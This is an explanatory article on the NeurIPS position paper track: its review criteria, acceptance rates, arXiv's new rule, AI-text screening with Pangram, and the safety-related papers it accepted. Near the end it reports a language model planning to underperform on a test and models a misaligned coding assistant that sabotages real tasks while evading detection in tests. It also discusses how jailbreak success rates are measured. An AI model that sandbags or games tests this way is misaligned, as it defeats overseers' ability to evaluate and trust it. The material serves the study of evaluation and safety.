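# The NeurIPS Position Paper Track as a Venue for AI Safety and Governance Arguments

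## What is the NeurIPS position paper track, and what does it ask of a paper?

The NeurIPS Position Paper Track is the part of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) that publishes position papers, which argue for a view about what should be done instead of reporting a new result. It opened in 2025, a year after the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) opened its own position paper track, and its rules closely follow ICML's. NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations are the three leading conferences in machine learning.

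In machine learning, the conference paper is usually the final publication, not a step toward a journal article as in many other fields. Researchers in the field prefer conferences to journals by a wide margin, according to *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), because conferences review and publish faster and bring more visibility. That proposal rests partly on the idea that the prestige of NeurIPS can make a neglected kind of work respectable, which also applies to position papers. A blog post may reach many readers, but a paper in the NeurIPS proceedings also goes on the author's publication record. Credit for it is not guaranteed, however. Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, suggest that hiring and tenure committees may regard a paper proposing an untried direction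 as speculation.

### How conference review works

NeurIPS publishes original research in its main track. Authors submitted 21,575 papers to it in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, and the organisers accepted 5,290 (24.52%) of the 2025 papers, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

Authors upload an anonymous PDF to OpenReview, a website that many conferences use to run peer review. The organisers can reject a paper that breaks the submission rules before they assign reviewers, which is called a desk rejection. Each remaining paper goes to several reviewers and an area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers and recommends decisions. Review is double-blind, so reviewers and area chairs do not see the authors' names, and authors do not see theirs.

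Under NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), main-track reviewers had about five weeks to read papers and write reviews. They graded each paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gave it an overall score from 1 to 6. Authors then had a week to write a rebuttal, or reply to the reviews. Reviewers discussed the paper with the authors for a week, then privately with the area chair and one another for another week. The area chair wrote a meta-review, a summary of the reviews with a recommendation, and agreed on a first decision with a senior area chair. The program chairs, who run the whole track, made the final decision. In 2025 they rejected some highly rated papers because the area chair and senior area chair agreed on a serious problem that the reviewers had missed.

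The position track also has reviewers and area chairs, and it follows the same double-blind rule. But in 2025 its chairs replaced the rebuttal with an author survey, as NeurIPS (2025) explained after the decisions.

### From ICML to NeurIPS

The idea came from the program chairs of ICML 2024. Kolter, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *ICML 2024*, wrote that as machine learning had grown, many of its most important discussions had moved outside technical papers, and that they wanted to give those discussions a place at the conference. Kiri Wagstaff chaired the new track and sent out the call on 20 December 2023. Wagstaff (2023), in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, suggested topics including the concerns of "the AI ethics community or the AI/AGI safety community" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Three weeks later Wagstaff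 posted six review criteria. ICML told authors in its general call that it expected similar acceptance rates in the position track and the main track.

NeurIPS followed on 2 April 2025. Engelhardt and Rudin (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, justified the track by saying that people now encounter AI in many settings, some of them high-stakes, and that the researchers who design the methods should take part in the debate about their effects. Two months later, Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, credited Wagstaff's team and said they wanted the two tracks to become distinct. The tracks differed little in the first year, and much of the NeurIPS call matches ICML's 2025 call word for word.

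### What reviewers judge

In its 2025 call for papers, NeurIPS said reviewers would judge a submission mainly on whether it presented "a compelling position that warrants greater exposure" among machine learning researchers, regardless of whether the reviewers agreed with it.

This differs from the main track, where a reviewer who finds the central claim wrong has good grounds to reject the paper. For example, a position-track reviewer might think that governments should never license the training of large AI models, and receive a competent paper in favour of licensing. Under the rule, that reviewer should recommend acceptance if the field would benefit from debating the argument. A reader therefore cannot infer from acceptance that the reviewers believed the conclusion, only that they thought it deserved a hearing. Reviewers may find it hard to keep the two judgments apart, because the rule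 uses the word "compelling", and few people find an argument compelling while thinking it badly mistaken.

Under this general test, NeurIPS set seven criteria. The first, position, requires authors to clearly state a position on a machine learning topic. It can be an argument for or against a research direction, a call to action, a value statement, a policy proposal, or a recommendation about how the field conducts and evaluates research. An argument for one algorithm does not qualify. Wagstaff's examples for 2024 did not include policy proposals, but both conferences included them in 2025, which made it clearer that papers about regulation were welcome.

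Support means clear reasoning, with evidence "where appropriate". Authors need not run an experiment or prove a theorem. NeurIPS left each reviewer to decide how much evidence is appropriate, which is hard to judge for claims about future systems because direct evidence may not exist yet.

To meet the significance criterion, authors must show that their topic is important because of its scope, impact, timeliness, risks or benefits. A weak proposal about a grave risk could therefore meet it. ICML reworded its version of the criterion for 2026, and authors there must now show that the position itself is important.

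Discussion potential is the likelihood that the topic will start constructive, useful discussion among people at NeurIPS. The organisers repeated here that the reviewer need not agree with the paper, and elsewhere in the call they welcomed controversial topics. A paper whose conclusion everyone already accepts would presumably do badly on this criterion, even if it were sound.

Under the alternative views criterion, authors should describe and answer at least one viable opposing position, not a strawman. NeurIPS qualified this with "if relevant".

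Communication quality means good organisation and clear writing. Context, the last of the seven, means discussing and citing the literature and events relevant to the position. Including events suits governance authors, who may need to cite a new law or an accident as much as earlier papers.

None of the seven criteria used in 2025 required a position to be new, although main-track reviewers grade originality. Authors could in principle succeed with a familiar case for outside audits of AI companies if they argued it well. NeurIPS added novelty when it rewrote the criteria for 2026.

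### Format, topics and the difference from ICML

The title must state the paper's position. In NeurIPS's invented examples, "Stop Research on Psychic Properties of Machine Learning" is acceptable and "Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning" is not. The abstract must state the position briefly, and the introduction must state it in bold. Papers can be up to nine pages long, as in the main track. Authors do not complete the main track's checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact, even if their position paper contains new data. Accepted papers appear in the conference proceedings, and their authors present them as posters or talks.

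Safety and governance work fits several topics in the 2025 call, including regulation (such as licensing, evaluation, disclosures and monitoring after deployment), open-source versus closed-source models, and the ethics of deploying AI systems. The organisers also asked how the field's work could serve "positive or destructive ends" in government, the military, medicine, public policy or law. Neither conference's 2025 call repeated Wagstaff's explicit mention of the safety community, though both lists of topics were open-ended.

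The two tracks differ most clearly in how they treat opposing views. ICML required every 2025 position paper to include an "Alternative Views" section, and two days before the deadline it clarified that the section had to be in the main body, where reviewers would read it, rather than in an appendix. At NeurIPS the section was optional. A reviewer could still mark a paper down for ignoring an obvious objection, since alternative views were among the seven criteria, but the authors could reply that the criterion applied only where relevant. NeurIPS kept the section optional in 2026, while encouraging it. ICML became stricter that year. It called for positions that are "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives", and added a criterion requiring authors to say who should take which steps.

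A smaller difference is that ICML requires position paper titles to begin with "Position:", while NeurIPS (2025) told authors that they did not need such a label. Readers who see a NeurIPS position paper in a reference list may easily mistake it for main-track research.

### One claim, three outcomes

Suppose some researchers think frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, should publish the methods behind their safety evaluations. Developers run these evaluations to find out, for example, whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

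To turn this into a main-track paper, the team needs a finding. It could rerun several developers' tests with different prompts, numbers of attempts and software tools, and measure how much the scores change. If undisclosed settings change the results a great deal, that is new knowledge about evaluation. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* invited original research on topics including the replicability and validity of evaluations. Reviewers would ask whether the experiment was sound and whether anyone had done it before. The paper might end by recommending disclosure, but a reviewer who disliked the recommendation would have little reason to reject the measurements.

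For a position paper, the team can leave the experiment out. It might choose the title "Frontier Developers Should Publish Their Evaluation Methods" and repeat that sentence in bold in the introduction. The team could argue that governments and customers rely on developers' statements that a model is safe, but outsiders can't check those statements without knowing how the developer tested the model. Developers should therefore publish their prompts, scoring rules and number of attempts. To show that outsiders need these details, the team would cite other people's failed attempts to reproduce published results. It would also have to answer serious objections, such as that published tests leak into training data and stop measuring anything, or that a detailed test for weapons knowledge is itself a guide for misuse. A good answer might be to exempt the dangerous questions from publication and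 give them to a government institute. A reviewer who still preferred secrecy could accept the paper under the 2025 rule.

Our imaginary team could argue for the same belief and still be desk-rejected. The title "A Perspective on Evaluation Disclosure" would fail because it doesn't say which side the paper takes. Engelhardt and Gorman also rejected papers that had the wrong format or whose argument they had trouble understanding. The team could also go wrong by building a new evaluation toolkit, arguing that every developer should publish its methods by adopting that toolkit, and offering benchmark scores as evidence. Engelhardt and Gorman called such submissions "semi-technical papers" and desk-rejected them because they thought technical reviewers were better placed to assess them. The team would do better to send the toolkit to a technical track and argue for disclosure separately.

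### arXiv's rule on position papers

Until the autumn of 2025, researchers could often share a position paper with the field without going through a conference, by posting it on arXiv, the free repository where most AI researchers put their work before peer review. On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began to require proof that a journal or conference had accepted a position paper after peer review. The requirement also covers review articles, which summarise existing research. Moderators are likely to reject either kind of paper without that proof.

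arXiv gave the volume of submissions as its reason. In a statement quoted by the news site 404 Media, it blamed language models for making papers without new results "fast and easy to write". It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. Its moderators are volunteers, and it does not have the means to check quality in depth, so it chose to rely on other people's peer review. Neither 404 Media nor The Decoder, another news site, reported a count for position papers, so it is harder to tell what share of the submissions they made up.

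arXiv's formal policy changed little. *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces among the content arXiv does not typically accept, and moderators had been accepting position papers at their discretion. arXiv still welcomes research papers on the social impact of technology. In the example above, the team could still post the experiment on undisclosed test settings the day they finished it, but they would have to wait for a venue to accept the argument for disclosure before posting that.

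This made the conference tracks more important. Acceptance used to add standing to a position paper that people could already read on arXiv, and now it is also how such a paper gets onto arXiv. The process is slow and uncertain. In 2026 NeurIPS took submissions until 6 May and scheduled decisions for 24 September, twenty weeks later. In 2025 it accepted only about 8% of the position papers it considered.

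One objection is that the rule hurts authors early in their careers. A well-known professor can attract readers to an argument on a personal website, and a large AI company has its own blog. A doctoral student has neither, and also loses the status that a complete paper on arXiv can itself confer in computer science and AI, as one commentator observed in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. Substitutes often depend on where an author works. Stanford's library, for example, responded to the rule by inviting Stanford authors to use the Stanford Digital Repository.

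The objection has force, but the earlier practice also put newcomers at a disadvantage. 404 Media reported that arXiv's moderators had made exceptions for review articles when the work was of academic interest and came from a known researcher. Double-blind reviewers at least do not see the author's name. Newcomers have mainly lost the chance to post quickly or to post after a rejection, because a position paper now has to stay off arXiv until a venue accepts it.

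## How were submissions selected in 2025 and 2026?

In its first year, the position track was much harder to get into than the main track. Authors submitted 657 position papers in 2025, and the chairs desk-rejected 140 of them (21%), as Engelhardt and Gorman reported. After withdrawals, 496 papers remained for full consideration, and NeurIPS accepted 40.

NeurIPS gave the acceptance rate as about 8%, or 40 out of 496. Out of all 657 submissions, the rate was 6%. The main track accepted 24.52% of its valid submissions that year, which is three to four times the position track's rate, depending on which total is used.

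People did all the desk screening, without AI. Up to three chairs looked at each paper, and they checked every rejection a second time. The chairs gave rejected authors only a few notes of explanation and apologised for this. They then wrote to the authors individually and, after some internal debate, sent a few of the rejected papers to reviewers.

### Why there were so few places

The chairs deliberately accepted few papers because they planned to offer each accepted author new presentation formats and individual advice on communicating the argument, so that the papers would start a public discussion. They told authors who were rejected despite high scores that they were "in good company", and said that some papers of high technical merit needed too much specialist knowledge for a broad discussion. In the main track, by contrast, space played a negligible role in decisions, according to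 NeurIPS.

A rejection in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that a position paper was bad. An acceptance partly reflects what the chairs thought would make a good public discussion.

Some people complained that the track was too exclusive and left too little room for different viewpoints. The chairs replied that the 40 accepted papers touched on many of the topics the community had raised. This answers only part of the complaint, because a set of papers can cover many topics while presenting only one side of each. The chairs stood by their choice for 2025 but recommended that future tracks get the resources to accept more papers.

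### Papers that promoted a method

Engelhardt and Gorman desk-rejected "semi-technical" papers, which promote the authors' own method, because they wanted technical reviewers to judge such papers. The argument for a method depends largely on its benchmark results, for example on whether the authors compared it fairly with other methods. The chairs suggested a workshop on the method as an alternative to the technical track.

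Many people in the field came to think the track was biased against technical topics. *What's new for the Position Paper Track at NeurIPS 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026) attributed this partly to the desk rejections, but acknowledged that the reviewers might also have been skewed towards certain kinds of expertise. The complaint seems at least partly right, since the 2025 chairs also rejected papers at the final stage for being too specialised or too focused on implementation.

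Authors can take a position on a technical subject without promoting their own method. For instance, a safety researcher could argue, without offering a monitoring tool, that developers should monitor their models' written reasoning. For 2026, NeurIPS explicitly invited technical positions and gave "Bayesian learning is crucial for LLMs" as an example.

### A survey instead of a rebuttal

In 2025, a survey replaced the rebuttal. Authors could use it to say how they would change the paper in response to their reviews. They could also request adjudication if they thought a reviewer had misbehaved. The chairs did not intend adjudication to change scores, but area chairs and program chairs could see both the requests and the surveys when they made their decisions.

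According to NeurIPS's *What's Next on the Position Paper Track* (2025), authors generally use rebuttals to clear up misunderstandings about their experiments, but reviewers of position papers do not evaluate experiments. The chairs wanted any argument about a paper's substance to happen in public. After the decisions, they added that the track had a tighter schedule and that research had found rebuttals can be biased and expose reviewers to "peer review bullying".

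Evidence from the main track gives some support to the worry about pressure on reviewers. The track's chairs noticed in 2025 that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion with the area chair.

The point about experiments is weaker, because a reviewer can misread an argument as easily as an experiment, for example by taking a proposal to license the largest AI models as a proposal to license all of them. A public discussion after the decision comes too late to fix that. The survey let authors point out the mistake, but not discuss it with the reviewer who had made it. Authors told the chairs they were frustrated that they could not discuss possible changes with reviewers. Adjudication was more useful for its own purpose. NeurIPS called it noisy but said it had been instrumental in identifying some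 cases of misconduct.

### Missing reviews and late decisions

About 35% of the track's reviewers in 2025 were unresponsive, which made it difficult for the chairs to get the minimum of three reviews they wanted for every paper. If each paper had three reviewers, and each reviewer independently had a 35% chance of not responding, only about 27% of papers would get all three reviews (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65). Even with five reviewers per paper, almost a quarter of papers would get fewer than three.

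The chairs had to find many emergency reviewers and missed their 18 September target for notifying authors. They blamed the new format, reviewers' uncertainty about what the track expected of them, and more dropouts than they had planned for. When they realised they would be late, they emailed authors to suggest preparing their papers for other conferences without waiting for decisions. Some rejected papers still missed the deadlines for resubmission elsewhere.

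### What changed in 2026

For 2026, NeurIPS gave authors a week to discuss their papers with reviewers, from 27 July to 3 August. It also planned to follow the other tracks' timelines closely and to make acceptance rates more consistent across the conference.

The position track now recruits reviewers from a pool it shares with the other tracks. This should bring in more technical expertise, and it prevents a reviewer from getting a full load of papers from two tracks at once. The shared pool helps less with papers that rely on law or political science, since most people in it are presumably machine learning researchers. NeurIPS partly addressed this by letting authors indicate their paper's main disciplines or methods at submission.

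If reviewers do not submit their position-track reviews on time, NeurIPS can withhold the reviews of their own papers, even papers in another track. The main track had already introduced such a policy in 2025. It could also reject a paper if a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer, which it did in 11 cases.

Authors had to explain in up to 250 words why their submission belonged in the position track. NeurIPS warned that it might reject papers that clearly met another track's criteria, and authors could not switch tracks after submitting. The explanation should help the chairs recognise semi-technical papers, and it makes authors consider whether the track fits before they submit. NeurIPS also rewrote its criteria to put more weight on how well authors argue.

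### Screening for AI-written text

The most contested change was a rule that authors must substantially write their papers themselves. They could use AI in their research, but could use it on the text only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". They had to declare how they had used it. Reviewers had to promise not to write their reviews with AI.

In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026), the 2026 chairs, Alex Lu, Seth Lazar and David Rugamer, and their two assistant chairs explained how they enforced the rule. They argued that authors who submit AI-generated text leave the work of checking it to reviewers, and that even when the text is sound, it is unclear who deserves credit for the ideas. They thought AI writing offers position papers too little benefit to justify these problems.

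To find violations, they used Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram splits a paper into passages, called windows, estimates the probability that each one contains AI-generated text, and flags those with a probability above 0.75. The paper's Pangram AI score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags, so a score of 1 (100%) doesn't mean that AI wrote every word.

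With Pangram's default windows of 250 to 350 words, 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) scored 100%. When the chairs ran the same test on other submissions, the figure was 8.2% for the 2025 position track and 2.1% for a sample from NeurIPS's 2026 track for datasets and evaluations. The chairs concluded that AI writing had increased across the conference, but that the position track in particular attracted it. One likely reason is that position papers need no experiment or dataset, so a language model can produce something that looks like a complete submission.

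The detector can flag a large window even if AI wrote only part of it. The chairs therefore tried smaller windows, testing them on ten position papers they had generated with ChatGPT. With windows of about 50 words, none of the ten scored 0.9 or higher. With windows of about 100 words, seven did, and all ten scored at least 0.7. The chairs chose the 100-word windows, accepting that they would miss some AI-written papers in order to make fewer false accusations. This change reduced the share of real submissions scoring at least 0.9 from 42.7% to 12.7%.

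The chairs then combined the scores with other evidence:

| Pangram AI score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | None | Desk rejection | 77 |
| 0.8 or higher | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this threshold, or had another desk rejection | Desk rejection | 79 |
| 0.5 or higher | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | Desk rejection | 22 |
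| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | None | Request for evidence | 123 |

The chairs desk-rejected 178 papers (18.4%) in total, normally without appeal, and for another 123 they asked the authors to show that they had followed the rule.

For example, Pangram would divide a paper of about 6,000 words into 60 windows of about 100 words. If it flags 54 of them, the score is 54 ÷ 60 = 0.9, and the chairs reject the paper without giving the authors a chance to submit evidence. If it flags 53, the score is 0.88, and the authors can still submit evidence unless one of the other conditions applies.

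The chairs gave 12.7% as both the share of papers that scored 0.9 or higher and the share whose authors had to provide evidence, which scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Both could be right, in which case about 123 papers scored at least 0.9, and the chairs counted 77 of them in the first row of the table and the other 46 or so under the further conditions. But they did not explain the match, and one of the percentages may be a mistake. The counts of 178 and 123 are safer to cite, and NeurIPS (2026) repeated them in its June newsletter.

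Authors who received a request had until 15 June to share an online version history of their paper. They had to identify a version from before they used AI, a version from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the final text. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. This test is reasonable for authors whose online editor saves every draft, but others may have had no version history to share, because the call for papers had not told them to keep one. The chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence.

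### How reliable was the screening?

The chairs tested Pangram on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency whose papers resemble many position papers. The FAccT papers predate the release of ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or higher, even with the larger default windows.

They also tested whether the detector, Pangram, would flag permitted uses of AI. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alter or replace a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers, in ways ranging from proofreading to writing a new passage from scratch. Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible uses and none of the permissible ones. When GPT-5.5 completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged the result if AI had supplied 20% or less of the text.

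Ten passages is a small sample. If a detector makes no mistakes in ten independent trials, its error rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. With no mistakes in 159 trials, the limit falls to about 1.9%, or at most 18 wrongly flagged papers among 969. The true number could be far lower, since the chairs cited audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%. But nobody could have used ChatGPT to polish the 2022 papers, so the evidence that permitted copy-editing won't get a paper flagged comes mainly from the ten passages.

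Critics pointed out that nobody knows how often Pangram wrongly flags the kind of papers that people submitted. Asleep-Requirement13, a pseudonymous user of Reddit's machine learning forum, made an early version of this criticism, calling the detector uncalibrated. The user ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%, but added that this did not necessarily mean AI had written them. A web article, *NeurIPS 2026 Used an AI Detector to Reject Papers*, credits a similar criticism to a LinkedIn post by the researcher S. Berezin. It is unclear whether Berezin is the Reddit user. The article also attributes the 69% score to a rejected submission, but the Reddit user had reported it for a chair's paper.

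The criticism is right about the submissions themselves, because the chairs had no independent way of knowing who wrote them, but it wrongly implies that nobody tested Pangram on academic writing about machine learning. The chairs' own scores don't show that the main thresholds were too low, since 0.69 is well below 0.8. They matter more for the 22 papers that the chairs rejected at 0.5 or higher because the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. If a person can write a paper unaided and score 0.69, the chairs could reject that paper because its author truthfully denied using AI.

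Random errors are unlikely to push a paper to 0.9, because Pangram would have to make the same mistake in dozens of windows. A consistent error is more plausible, since an author whose ordinary style resembles a chatbot's could set off the detector throughout the paper. Authors who draft in another language and translate with AI face a related problem, because the chairs classed AI translation as only borderline permissible.

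A detector can also be accurate and still lead to bad decisions. In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica (2026) imagined three types of author. Type A authors do their own thinking and much of their own writing, type B authors leave much of both to AI, and type C authors have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. A good detector almost never flags type A, but it flags types B and C at the same rate. The chance that a flagged paper comes from a type B author is therefore roughly the number of type B authors divided by the number of type B and C authors combined.

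With illustrative shares of 40% for type B and 20% for type C, that chance is two-thirds. If wrongly rejecting a good paper is twice as bad as accepting a bad one, rejection becomes worthwhile at exactly two-thirds. If type C's share rises to 25%, the chance falls to about 62%, so the chairs should not reject on the flag alone. Jessica made up these numbers to show which assumptions matter, and still thought the flood of AI-generated papers was the bigger threat for now.

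Type C authors did break the track's rule, however, because it covered who wrote the text as well as who had the ideas. In their case, the dispute is over whether NeurIPS should have such a rule. The detector's error rate matters most to type A authors, and a mistake harms them more now that arXiv requires position papers to be accepted elsewhere first.

### The 2026 results

NeurIPS was due to announce its decisions on position papers on 24 September 2026, but it has not reported on its blog how many it accepted or how many of the 123 papers remained after the request for evidence. It did announce other results that autumn, including the 16 papers in its reproducibility challenge (NeurIPS, *MLRC 2026*, 2026). The topics of its October newsletter did not include the position track (NeurIPS, 2026).

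After the 178 rejections, 791 of the 969 submissions remained, or 668 if the 123 were also removed. Other desk rejections and withdrawals would lower both numbers. If NeurIPS applied the main track's 2025 acceptance rate to the remaining papers, it would have accepted about 160 to 195, at least four times as many as in the first year.

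## Which safety and governance arguments has the track published?

In 2025 the track published a dozen papers on AI governance, a few on how to test AI systems, and almost nothing on the danger of losing control of them.

### What the 2025 papers were about

Readers can identify all 40 accepted papers from the reference list in the audit by Yang and colleagues, although the list does not label them. It contains 95 NeurIPS papers in two runs of 40 and 55, each in order of OpenReview identifier. The audit covers 40 accepted and 55 rejected NeurIPS papers, which suggests that the run of 40 contains the accepted ones. The conference programme supports this reading, since all six papers in NeurIPS's *Oral 4C Position Paper Panels* (2025) are in that run.

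Each paper counts once in the table, under the main subject of its title. Governance covers law, public policy, and who controls AI or profits from it. Evaluation covers whether tests and monitoring of AI systems give trustworthy results. Alignment means getting AI systems to act on people's goals and values, and catastrophic risk means mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

| Group | Papers | Subjects |
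|---|---|---|
| Governance | 12 | Military AI (2), machine unlearning and the law (2), payment and bargaining for data (2), robots and other embodied AI, personalised generative AI, fundamental rights, democratic control, scientific consensus on policy, compulsory release of small research models |
| Evaluation | 5 | Strategic behaviour in tests, attack success rates, benchmarks, AI models as judges, monitoring of medical AI |
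| Alignment | 1 | Alignment between people and AI in both directions |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | |
| Other | 22 | |

The first three groups make up 18 of the 40 papers (45%). A looser rule would add four borderline papers, such as one on teaching schoolchildren to find flaws in AI systems by attacking them.

None of the 40 titles contains the word "safety", and none indicates an argument that people could lose the ability to correct AI systems or shut them down. ICML's 2025 track did publish a paper of this kind, "Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment", by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They worry that people could gradually lose their influence over society as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. It is the only one of ICML's 73 accepted papers in the audit with existential risk in its title. At a rate of one in 73, a set of 40 papers would more likely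 than not contain none, so the difference between the two conferences could easily be due to chance.

It is unclear whether NeurIPS received few such papers or rejected them. Yang and colleagues could see only 55 of the 456 papers that NeurIPS rejected after full consideration, because rejected papers are no longer public if their authors withdraw them. One of the 55 argues that alignment needs formal control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system's behaviour within bounds.

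### Alignment in both directions

In the one alignment paper, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) argue that most alignment research leaves out half the problem. It focuses on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but people's habits, preferences and values also change as they use AI. They therefore define alignment as two connected processes. In "aligning AI to humans", people specify what they want and use this to train, steer and customise AI. In "aligning humans to AI", people learn to understand AI, criticise it, work with it and adapt to it.

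Suppose a hospital uses AI to read scans. Aligning the AI to humans would include training it to flag what radiologists consider urgent. Aligning humans to the AI would include teaching radiologists when the system tends to be wrong, and checking that they can still spot a tumour without it.

Shen and colleagues reviewed over 400 papers, mostly from January 2019 to January 2024, in machine learning, natural language processing and human-computer interaction. They found that researchers often used words such as "intentions", "preferences" and "values" interchangeably, although these can conflict, as when a person prefers something harmful or intends something unethical. They chose values as the goal of alignment. They also found that researchers often overlooked some values, such as loyalty and environmental protection.

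A literature review is good evidence that researchers have done little work on loyalty, but weak evidence that they should do more. That shortage is a problem only if AI systems ought to reflect loyalty, which requires a separate argument.

Under the two-way definition, a chatbot could also seem to succeed by gradually persuading its users to want whatever it offers. People and AI would be better matched, but few would call that a good outcome. Shen and colleagues partly guard against this by including criticism of AI in the human half of the definition, but anyone who uses it still needs a standard for when people should refuse to adapt.

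Other researchers think "alignment" already covers too much. In a position paper at ICML in 2026, Tushita Jha, Rory Švarc and Mateusz Bagiński distinguished three concepts of alignment and argued that work that promotes one can hinder another. They want researchers to specify the source and nature of the harm they have in mind. By that standard, adding human adaptation to the definition helps only if researchers say which half of the definition they are working on.

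### Can people trust safety tests?

The accepted paper closest to the topic of loss of control is *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025). Safety testing relies on the assumption that a system's behaviour in the test is informative about its behaviour in use. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues argue that this assumption is likely to fail as AI systems get better at recognising tests and adjusting to them.

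A system doesn't need desires or consciousness to behave differently when it is tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. In an experiment on digital evolution, researchers tried to eliminate organisms that copied themselves quickly, but ended up with organisms that slowed down only during the checks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, a language model, took a biology test whose documentation said that a high score would prevent its deployment. It planned in its written reasoning to give some wrong answers, but then suspected that the test was of its ethics and submitted the correct ones.

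Kovařík and colleagues also argue that game theory, the mathematics of strategic decisions, can expose weak assumptions in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and uses it for 10,000 real tasks only if it passes every test. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, with the goal of planting security flaws in real code.

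A naive safety case might assume that a misaligned assistant plants a flaw in 1% of tasks, whatever the circumstances. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. After a clean result, the odds that the assistant is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose the assistant chooses its own rate of sabotage, *p*, but can't tell tests from real tasks. If its only goal is to plant as many flaws as possible in real code, it will maximise (1 − *p*)^1000 × 10,000*p* by choosing *p* = 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing and, if it does, plants about ten flaws. A clean result would still leave about a 27% chance that the assistant is misaligned (0.37 ÷ 1.37).

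If the assistant can always recognise a test, it can behave perfectly in all 1,000 and sabotage every real task, so its test results are no evidence of its intentions. It can also avoid detection if it only sometimes recognises a real task. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain a clue that never appears in a test. The assistant's best strategy is to sabotage only those tasks, which lets it plant about 100 flaws with no risk of failing a test. Running more tests of the same kind would not help, because they would not contain the clue either.

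Kovařík and colleagues stress that these are toy models, and the results are sensitive to the assumptions. The 37% figure assumes that the assistant gets no value from honest work. If it valued an honest task even one five-hundredth as much as a sabotaged one, its best choice in the same model would be never to sabotage anything, because it would have too much to lose from failing a test. The models can help identify which assumptions a safety case depends on, but a company can't use them to work out how many tests to run.

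People more worried than Kovařík and colleagues raise the hardest objection, which is that work on better tests may create a false sense of safety if a sufficiently capable AI will always be able to tell a test from reality. Kovařík and colleagues reply that the evidence that AI will always be able to do so is far from conclusive, and that more research would help settle the question. That is a good reason to study testing, but it doesn't justify relying on tests in the meantime.

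Test results can also mislead even when the AI isn't being strategic. In red teaming, testers attack an AI system to see whether they can make it do something harmful. They often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these rates often cannot support claims that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, than another. A comparison is meaningful only if both rates measure comparable things accurately.

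One of their examples comes from an earlier study of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to comply with harmful requests. On a version of Meta's Llama 2, the study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. But it generated 392 responses per request with its own method and picked the most promising one, and generated only one response per request with the rival. A request with a 1% chance of working each time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts (1 − 0.99^392), so the higher score might reflect the extra attempts more than a better method.

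Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent 160 harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak, on a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best scored 88% on this model. The two tests used different people or programs to judge whether an attack worked, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

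Some of the 160 requests were not really harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. In the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests.

Judges cause a further problem, because a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look worse. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time against systems A and B, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both:

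- On A, the judge recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes. The measured rate is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 46%.
- On B, it recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures. The measured rate is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 60%.

B looks considerably less safe, although the two are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a judge's errors separately for each system and each jailbreak.

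The argument is unusually easy to check because it uses short calculations and experiments that others can repeat. But the experiments cover only old Llama 2 models, and a few prominent examples cannot show how common the mistakes are. Researchers can also sometimes draw a sound conclusion from a mismatched comparison if they know which side had the advantage. For example, if the rival had won with its single response, that would have been good evidence that it was stronger.

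### What can the law ask of a model?

Lawmakers face a similar gap between what machine unlearning appears to do and what it does. Machine unlearning is a group of methods for making a trained model lose particular information, ideally without training a new model. Interest in it grew out of the European Union's right to erasure, which lets people ask companies to delete their personal data. Researchers and policymakers have since also proposed it for copyright and safety, for example to stop models from helping people make weapons.

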